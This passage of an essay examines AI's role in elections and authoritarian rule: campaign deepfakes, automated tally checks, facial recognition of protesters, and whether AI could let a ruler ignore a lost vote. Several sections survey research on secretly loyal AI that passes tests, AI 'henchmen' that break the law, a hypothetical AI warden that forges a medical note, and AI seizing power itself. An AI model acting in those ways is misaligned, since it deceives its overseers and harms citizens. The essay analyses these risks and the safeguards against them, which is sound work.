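Opposition parties have used AI to campaign when the authorities blocked normal campaigning. In December 2023 Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison and the police were breaking up his party's rallies, so the party held one online. Khan passed notes to his lawyers, his staff turned them into a speech, and software read it in a clone of his voice. The party told viewers that AI had produced the audio.

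The authorities also took away the party's symbol, a cricket bat, so its candidates had to run as independents, each with a different symbol. They still won more seats than any other group in February 2024, and the party used Khan's artificial voice to claim victory. But two rival parties formed the government. Khan's party accused officials of changing the totals and published forms from polling stations as evidence.

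The speech kept a jailed leader in the campaign, but his popularity would probably have won many of those seats anyway. A website where people could look up their local candidate's symbol may have been more useful. Before the vote, fake clips also worked against the party by seeming to show its politicians announcing a boycott.

In Belarus, the exiled opposition presented a chatbot named Yas Gaspadar as a candidate for the parliamentary election of February 2024. It answered questions about politics, and Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that nobody could arrest it. A chatbot like this can help an opposition reach voters it can't safely meet. But Yas Gaspadar was not on the ballot, and only parties loyal to Lukashenko took part, so voters still had no opposition candidate to choose.

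### Reading thousands of tally sheets

AI can help with one of the most tedious parts of an independent count, checking thousands of handwritten forms. Cantú's *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (2019) examines Mexico's 1988 presidential election, which the ruling party won amid accusations of fraud. Francisco Cantú, a political scientist, trained image-recognition software to spot altered numbers and ran it on pictures of about 53,000 tally sheets. The software found signs of alteration on roughly a third of them, more often at polling stations where the opposition had no representative. This analysis came three decades after the election, but an opposition could now run similar software on election night.

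Software that misreads forms can also create false suspicions. In Indonesia's 2024 election, officials photographed the results at each polling station, and an app called Sirekap converted the handwriting into numbers for a public website. It misread many of them, sometimes showing a candidate with several hundred more votes at a station than the station had voters. The election commission admitted errors at more than 2,300 polling stations and later removed the running totals from the site. The official result came from a separate manual count, but by then many people had taken the mistakes for fraud.

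An opposition using such software would need people to check any result that looks odd. If a program gets 99.5 per cent of 30,000 sheets right, it still gets 150 wrong. One extra digit can turn 72 votes into 772. Venezuela's opposition avoided this problem in 2024 because the voting machines printed a code on each sheet that a phone could scan.

AI helped Venezuelan journalists report anonymously after the disputed election, when the authorities arrested reporters and accused several of them of terrorism. In August a group of news organisations, coordinated by Colombia-based Connectas, launched video bulletins with two AI-generated presenters called La Chama and El Pana, roughly "the girl" and "the mate". About 100 journalists contributed without showing their faces or giving their names. The bulletins let them keep publishing what the state media left out, at a time when appearing on camera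 could lead to prison. The AI presenters could not protect reporters gathering news from the police, and they had no visible effect on whether Maduro stayed in office.

### Calling real evidence fake

As fakes become common, politicians can more easily dismiss genuine evidence, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In Serbia, according to Mašina, Vučić claimed that AI had produced a recording of a politician from his party urging members to attack opponents, but the recording was genuine. During the 2026 campaign, people made the same claim about real footage of a fire at a fortress in Niš and a real photograph of the Student List's lead candidate, Ilija Srdanović, swimming in a religious ceremony.

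In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether such denials work, using five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians kept more support when they called a written report of a scandal fake, but this did little for them when people had seen a video. They ran the experiments before convincing AI videos were common, so denying a video may work better now.

Fakes can also make an honest opposition look like the side that cheats. In a fake recording that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Robert Fico's party, then in opposition, beat Progressive Slovakia by about five points, after leading by at most 1.5 points in the final polls. Demény and colleagues think the recording contributed to the difference. It may have, but polls often miss by a few points anyway.

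Photographs of tally sheets are now easy to forge, too. A convincing set is much harder to produce, because thousands of sheets must match the copies that other parties' representatives took home. The authorities could also refute a forgery by publishing their own results for each polling station, which Venezuela's election commission never did. An opposition that collects signed paper copies from nearly every polling station is still in a fairly strong position, but one with a few dozen photographs is weaker than it would have been in 2018.

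### Cameras and protest

The main study of AI and protest, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), examines facial recognition in China. It combines records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition technology, along with more high-resolution cameras.

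The researchers used weather to test whether facial recognition reduced later protest, because some weather makes people more likely to protest and no local government can control it. Simply comparing places with and without the technology wouldn't have worked, because the authorities bought more of it where they expected trouble. In areas that had already bought a lot of it, weather that encourages protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. Companies that won the contracts also produced 49 percent more software products over the next two years, so the spending helped the industry grow.

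The evidence from weather isn't conclusive, because areas that bought more AI may also have bought other things that discouraged protest, although the researchers adjusted for differences such as wealth. The study also mostly covers small, local incidents. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later traced some of the protesters.

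The same technology has spread to countries that do hold elections. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. Reuters reported in 2023 that cameras had helped Russian police arrest hundreds of protesters, many of them after the demonstrations ended.

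Those later arrests could weaken the protection of a large crowd, because police who can't arrest everyone on the day can use the recordings to arrest people at home over the following months. Punishing everyone would still require enough officers and courts, and a government willing to face the anger it would cause.

In 2025, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended a banned Pride march in Budapest. More than 100,000 people came anyway, making it by far the largest Pride march the country had seen, and the police decided not to fine them. The threat of being identified and fined may have kept some people at home, but it may also have turned the march into a wider protest against Orbán.

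Protesters have also used facial recognition to identify police. In September 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist living in Los Angeles, released a video of software that reconstructed the faces of masked riot officers and matched them with photographs online. An officer who thinks people can identify him may refuse to beat protesters. But an officer who has already beaten them has even more reason to keep Lukashenko in power, and no Belarusian police unit changed sides.

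### What do Orbán's and Vučić's defeats tell us about better AI?

In the 2026 elections, AI-made videos and control of most television did not save two governments that had become deeply unpopular. Better videos might not have saved them either, because both faced challengers whom many voters trusted more. But the tools were improving during the campaigns. Janjić said that AI images looked less artificial than they had a year earlier. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* predicts that politicians elsewhere will copy Fidesz's methods.

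Both sets of campaigners used AI mainly to make and spread propaganda. Neither seems to have used persuasive chatbots on a large scale, and people still ran the polling stations and commanded the police. We can therefore learn very little from the two defeats about AI that could do those people's jobs.

The videos may also have worked better than the results suggest. If they moved two per cent of voters from Tisza to Fidesz, they cut Tisza's winning margin from almost 19 points to 15. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in a landslide, but a shift only slightly larger would have changed who won Turkey's 2023 run-off.

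## Would rule entrenched by powerful AI close the electoral route?

Milošević lost power in 2000 because miners stopped digging coal, police let a crowd through and the army stayed out. AI systems doing the same work might have carried on as ordered. This is the main reason to worry about AI-entrenched rule, in which AI does the persuading, watching, administering and coercing for which rulers have so far needed people. The argument goes like this:

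1. Rulers who lost elections left office because people they depended on refused to help them, or looked likely to.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work.
3. A ruler who controls such AI could keep governing even if people refused.
4. An opposition could therefore win the vote, prove that it had won, and still not take office.

AI would have to be much more capable than what Orbán or Vučić used in 2026 to close the electoral route. The argument that it would do so is also stronger for some of an opposition's needs than for others.

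### Who would no longer be needed?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to small groups that seize power, including elected leaders who refuse to give it up. Such a leader has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. With advanced AI, he could replace them with systems loyal to him personally. A developer could also build systems that secretly serve one person while appearing to work for everyone.

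O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call AI systems that would break the law for their boss "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law for a ruler may later go to prison, and the Belgrade police commanders had to think about their own futures under Koštunica. An AI system has no such fear, so unless someone has designed it to obey the law, its main reason to do so is to keep its boss out of trouble.

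An AI official could also deceive people who would otherwise refuse to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine. The staff believe the note, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If AI systems gave human staff their orders and information, a ruler might be able to misuse those staff without their knowledge.

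People could lose this kind of influence without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may stop depending on citizens simply because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the courts. Security forces restrain a ruler because they can refuse particular orders, and because his dependence on them limits how much he can harm the part of the population they come from. Automating their work would weaken both restraints.

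Kulveit and colleagues also mention that AI officials, if the government can control them, don't build power bases of their own. This matters for elections because Yushchenko, Mahathir and Magyar all came from inside the systems they defeated. A ruler who gave senior jobs to AI would have fewer former colleagues who could run against him.

A ruler with powerful AI might not need a capable successor. Kenya's ruling party split in 2002 over President Moi's choice of heir, and the opposition won that year's election. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, could remove this kind of opening. Such AI could preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals and pursue them for millions of years. But the paper describes an institution that most of the world's economic and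 military powers have agreed to set up and protect. The ruler of a country the size of Serbia would still have to worry about stronger states.

### How much would a ruler have to automate?

In Slovakia and Malaysia, the rulers fell because too few members of parliament would support them, and AI can't cast votes in parliament. But a parliamentary vote removes a ruler only if officials and police act on it. In Slovakia, Mečiar could not have ignored 93 opposition deputies, because the civil service and police would probably have obeyed the new government. If AI systems under his sole control had done the work of the civil service and police, he might have tried to stay in power.

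A ruler could become much safer by replacing only some of his commanders with AI. Suppose that clearing a square takes ten commanders, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces eight of them, the ruler needs only the other two to obey, and the chance of that is 64 per cent.

Commanders watch one another, so each one's decision depends partly on what he expects the others to do. This helped the opposition in Belgrade, where signs that some units would not fight made others less willing to, but it helped Lukashenko in Belarus. AI could affect these expectations long before it could replace a police force. An officer who believes the ruler can manage without him has less to gain by refusing orders and more to lose, so he may obey even if the belief is wrong.

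On the other hand, the people a ruler still needs become more important. An opposition that once had to win over hundreds of officers might need only a few technicians who can shut a system down. But a ruler can watch and reward a few technicians more easily than a whole army, and technicians who refused orders would find it harder to hide among others doing the same.

### Which of the opposition's needs could AI remove?

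The table considers each need separately. The third column describes AI at the end of 2026.

| What the opposition needs | What AI would have to do | How close AI is | What would still help the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination between parties | Find and exploit disagreements, or identify the challenger most worth barring | It can search messages and polls if the government has them, but breaking up an alliance takes more than information | Deals that need little trust, as in Istanbul; voters who unite without a deal between parties |
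| Independent media | Flood people with propaganda and suppress critical reports faster than others can copy them | Close for making and sorting material, much further from controlling what people tell each other | Foreign outlets, private messages, visits to towns and villages |
| Turnout | Convince opposition supporters, one by one, that voting is pointless or dangerous | Chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but neither the Hungarian nor the Serbian campaign seems to have used them widely | Rallies and posters that show people they are not alone; a secret ballot |
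| Vote monitoring | Run the voting and counting itself, without a paper record | Technically feasible in part, but people still count paper ballots in most of the countries discussed here | Paper ballots and signed copies in the hands of rival parties |
| Courts | Write rulings, or take over from judges | It can draft legal documents, but human judges still sign the rulings | Judges who can refuse to sign, if the ruler hasn't already packed the court |
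| Defection | Direct, watch and eventually replace officials, police and soldiers | Fairly close for much office work, far from controlling a large crowd | Officers who must carry out orders in person; technicians who can refuse |
| Economic leverage | Keep electricity, transport and tax revenue going during a strike | It does a growing share of office work but little physical work | Miners, drivers and engineers; foreign customers and lenders |

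Vote monitoring would probably survive longest, because AI can't alter signed paper tally sheets that the opposition has already collected. A ruler could abolish paper ballots or expel the opposition's witnesses, but he could do that without AI, and everyone would notice. Accurate tally sheets would still be of limited use if nobody could act on them, as Venezuela's opposition found in 2024.

Citizens' economic leverage is more vulnerable to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose influence when employers can turn to AI, and governments to care less about citizens who no longer provide most of their revenue. They compare such governments with those that depend on oil revenue. Suppose taxes on workers and their spending provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue. A general strike that stops half of those tax payments would cut total revenue by 40 per cent. If taxes on AI companies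 later provided most of the revenue and workers only 20 per cent, the same strike would cut it by 10 per cent.

That comparison leaves out what the strikers do. Kolubara's miners paid little tax, but without their coal Belgrade had blackouts. An AI-run state would depend even more on electricity, because its computers need it. Until robots can mine coal and repair power lines, a few thousand miners and line workers could have more leverage than the Kolubara strikers had in 2000. Kulveit and colleagues' general point would then apply mostly to office workers, whose jobs AI can do sooner.

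AI is therefore unlikely to remove all these needs at once. It will probably be able to run an office, search through messages and advise a minister well before it can hold back a crowd of half a million. In the meantime, a ruler might manage without most of his civil service but still depend on his police.

### A ruler who never needs to cheat

None of this machinery matters if most voters support the ruler. Erdoğan and Orbán both won some elections with more than half the vote, though on unfair terms. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and good public services are surely part of the reason. AI could help a government persuade voters or govern well, and so keep a real majority.

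Persuasion can matter a lot over time even if it moves few votes in any one election. Suppose that a ruler's share of a two-candidate vote averages 50 per cent, and varies between elections with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, persuasion would have these effects:

| Points AI persuasion adds to the ruler's share | Chance of losing one election | Chance of losing at least one of five |
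|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 4 | 21% | 70% |
| 8 | 5% | 25% |

A ruling party would gain four points if every voter talked to its chatbot and 4 in 100 switched to its side. That is a lot to expect of a campaign tool, but it's more plausible if people get most of their news through AI assistants and the government can influence the answers. Voters would see those answers in private, so they might also know less about how many others were unhappy. Still, a four-point advantage would make defeat less common, not impossible, and a scandal or recession could outweigh it.

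People find it harder to object to a government that runs well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which AI has taken over much of the work of government, crime and petty corruption have fallen, and public services have improved. People still vote, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. A new government would inherit the same systems and might have trouble changing direction, so an opposition could win an election and still have little control over the state.

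A government that stays in power because it governs well has not closed the electoral route, though its voters may not want to use it. But from outside, a long-lived majority looks the same whether people are satisfied or have never heard of an alternative. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the government started to fail. The majority reflects real consent if voters would find out, a serious challenger could stand, and officials would accept the result. If any of these conditions fails, the ruler is entrenched even while he remains popular.

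Help from the state could also make voters more dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI takes many people's jobs and the government supports them with the proceeds, it gains economic power over them while losing its own need for their labor and taxes. Most of the electorate could then face the kind of pressure that observers reported on people in Hungary's public work schemes. A secret ballot would protect voters only if nobody could force them to photograph their ballots.

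### Would AI leave rulers misinformed?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, doubt that AI will simply make autocrats stronger. They think it can also harm an autocracy by reinforcing the ruler's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so an AI system that learns from what they write and do will overestimate their approval. Its reports then encourage the ruler to pursue policies that people were afraid to criticise. Democracies have biased systems too, but people there can complain about them, vote and protest.

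*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a formal model to explain why the problem may get worse. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment, but it also makes losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely and can leave even a calculating dictator badly misinformed.

Rulers' mistakes have helped oppositions before. Milošević called an early election that he lost, and Hun Sen let a rival return to Cambodia because he thought the rival was weak. AI might prevent some of these mistakes because it has no career to protect, which is one reason a minister may hide bad news. Hun Sen corrected his mistake by commissioning an honest poll, and a ruler who wanted the truth could use AI in much the same way.

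Bad information would also be less dangerous to a ruler whom nobody could remove. Milošević's mistake led to his removal because voters, miners and policemen could all act on it. If AI had replaced the people who refused to cooperate, he might have misjudged the country just as badly and stayed in power. Farrell and colleagues' argument therefore gives good reason to expect AI-run autocracies to govern badly, but weaker reason to expect them to fall.

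### Can challengers use the same AI?

Oppositions can use AI too, including freely available models that they train to persuade voters. AI could also give a poor opposition party some of the legal help, translation and analysis that the ruling party already gets from its staff. In that respect AI might make the contest fairer, since the incumbent usually has far more paid staff.

Access to AI helps an opposition much more with winning votes and checking the count than with taking office. Both sides can use the same chatbot, but only the government controls the police, the tax records and the street cameras. A better AI system doesn't give an opposition leader the authority to order troops back to barracks. The government may also be able to restrict the opposition's access to AI by blocking websites or pressuring companies.

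### How quickly would governments adopt it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to use it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Employees also know much that their organisations haven't written down, which makes it hard for AI to learn.

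They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer system for detecting sepsis in hospitals did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

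Some of the evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* is old for a subject that changes this fast. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI agents have become far more capable since then. The essay's main argument doesn't depend on those figures, because it predicts slow adoption even if the technology improves very quickly. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay underestimates how different superintelligent AI would be, and that it is popular partly because people would like it to be true.

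Safety is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument when it is applied to competitive authoritarian regimes. Regulators and lawsuits slow hospitals and carmakers in adopting AI, but a ruler who controls the courts can ignore them, and may not mind if a surveillance system wrongly flags a few thousand innocent people. Chinese local authorities bought more facial recognition within months of unrest. Still, a ruler has strong reasons to be careful with automated soldiers or police, since a serious error could kill his supporters or leave him undefended.

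Slow adoption of AI would give oppositions more chances to win. If it takes twenty years, and the country votes every four, there will be five elections. Governments that were making autocracies less democratic lost about 16 per cent of the elections in Hern and Jacob's data. At that rate, the chance of at least one defeat in five elections would be 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because AI would help the rulers more at each election.

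People might also slow the process down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing have good reason to interrupt that progress, and for some time they will still be able to vote and strike. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are similarly sceptical of sweeping predictions that AI will dissolve human institutions. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that any country or company that holds back may lose out to those that don't. That pressure is real but weaker for police forces and election offices, which don't have competitors.

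### Would rulers depend on the developers instead?

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI may come to depend on whoever builds and maintains it. Few companies can build the most capable systems, and most of them are in the United States or China. A company could refuse to serve him or switch off his access after a stolen election, so its engineers would have some of the influence that police commanders had in Belgrade.

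An AI company's influence over a ruler depends on what he buys. If he rents access to a system on the company's own computers, the company can cut him off. If he has a copy of the model on computers he controls, it usually can't. Anyone can already download capable models, though these are some months behind the best ones. He would still need chips, electricity and people to run them, but a stock of chips lasts for years, much longer than a general strike.

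The AI supplier may also want the ruler to stay in power. Russia offered Lukashenko police in 2020, and a foreign government could support a friendly ruler with AI in the same way. Its interests would then matter more than the voters'.

The AI may be unreliable. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it completely, because he can't easily use people to keep it under control. If its goals differed from his, it could take power for itself. A cautious ruler might therefore keep people in important positions. But he might not notice the danger, and voters would be no better off if the AI replaced him.

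### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most developed proposal for preserving refusal comes from O'Keefe and colleagues, who want the law to require AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders. They would also bar governments from using a system in sensitive jobs until someone had shown that it reliably obeyed the law. Older proposals of this kind involved translating a few legal rules into computer code, but they think this is no longer necessary because AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

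One legal difficulty is that laws apply to persons, and AI systems are not persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI to follow the law today with telling cows to follow it. The proposed solution is to give AI systems legal duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks for existing legal forms that could serve as a model. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, though the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) does not try to present a consensus.

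For oppositions, the larger difficulty is that competitive authoritarian rulers do much of their damage lawfully, or at least with a court's approval. The elections described earlier give an idea of what a law-following AI system might have done:

| Event | Likely response of law-following AI |
|---|---|
| Officials in Ukraine falsify the 2004 run-off | Refuse, because falsifying votes is a crime |
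| Mečiar's majority changes the election law four months before the vote | Comply, because parliament passed the law |
| Turkey's election council annuls İmamoğlu's first victory | Comply, because the council had the legal authority |
| Venezuela's supreme court confirms Maduro's victory in 2024 | Probably treat Maduro as president |
| A crowd storms the federal parliament in Belgrade in 2000 | Possibly help the police stop it, since breaking in is illegal |

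In Belgrade, the most awkward case, the police who stood aside did so mainly because they were tired of Milošević, unwilling to shoot their neighbours or worried about their own futures, not because they were enforcing the law. An AI system designed to be strictly lawful would have none of those motives, so it would not replace everything that human refusal has done for oppositions.

Law-following AI would still remove some of a ruler's worst options. Shooting peaceful protesters and inventing votes are crimes almost everywhere. Making them legal would take time and a compliant parliament, and would warn everyone of what the ruler intended. One could also require AI to respect human-rights treaties or an international court even when national courts disagree. But somebody would have to decide which foreign rules a country's own police systems should obey, and even many people who dislike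 their ruler would object to that.

### Hidden loyalties, equal access and keeping people in the job

A law-following system is no use if it secretly serves the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties by looking for signs in their training and behaviour that they would favour one person or group. Such checks are difficult because a system might behave well in tests but differently in a crisis. In a competitive authoritarian regime, the ruler's appointees would also probably be the people who check and certify the ruler's systems.

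The boards that ran polling stations in Serbia and Hungary are a better model. Rival parties could appoint members to them, because neither side was trusted to supervise itself. Parties could have a similar right to appoint technicians who inspect any AI used in elections or policing and confirm that the version in use is the one they tested. The ruler could expel the technicians, as officials in Donetsk expelled Yushchenko's representatives, but the expulsion would at least be visible.

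Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want more than one group to have access to the most capable AI. For elections, this could mean giving opposition parties the same systems as the government on the same terms, much as some countries give all parties free broadcasting time. This would prevent a ruling party from having the only first-rate campaign adviser or fraud detector, but, like AI that anyone can download, it would do little about the police.

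A simpler protection is to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most. O'Keefe and colleagues are cautious about banning AI from government altogether, because they expect it to improve public services and think governments may need it to supervise other AI and keep up with foreign rivals. These reasons are weaker for automating elections. Hungarian polling stations counted by hand in 2026 and the results appeared the same evening, so a country would gain little by removing the people who can refuse to sign a false tally. A country could also require a human officer to approve and carry out any use of force against a crowd. This would cost more, and officers can obey terrible orders, as they did in Minsk, but they can also refuse.

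Any of these rules would have to be in place before a ruler wanted to break them. A parliament can repeal its own laws, and from 2010 Orbán often had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution too. Restrictions that developers build into their systems are harder for a national government to remove, unless it can get an equally good system elsewhere. But these restrictions would also let a private company, usually a foreign one, decide which of an elected government's orders the police could carry out.
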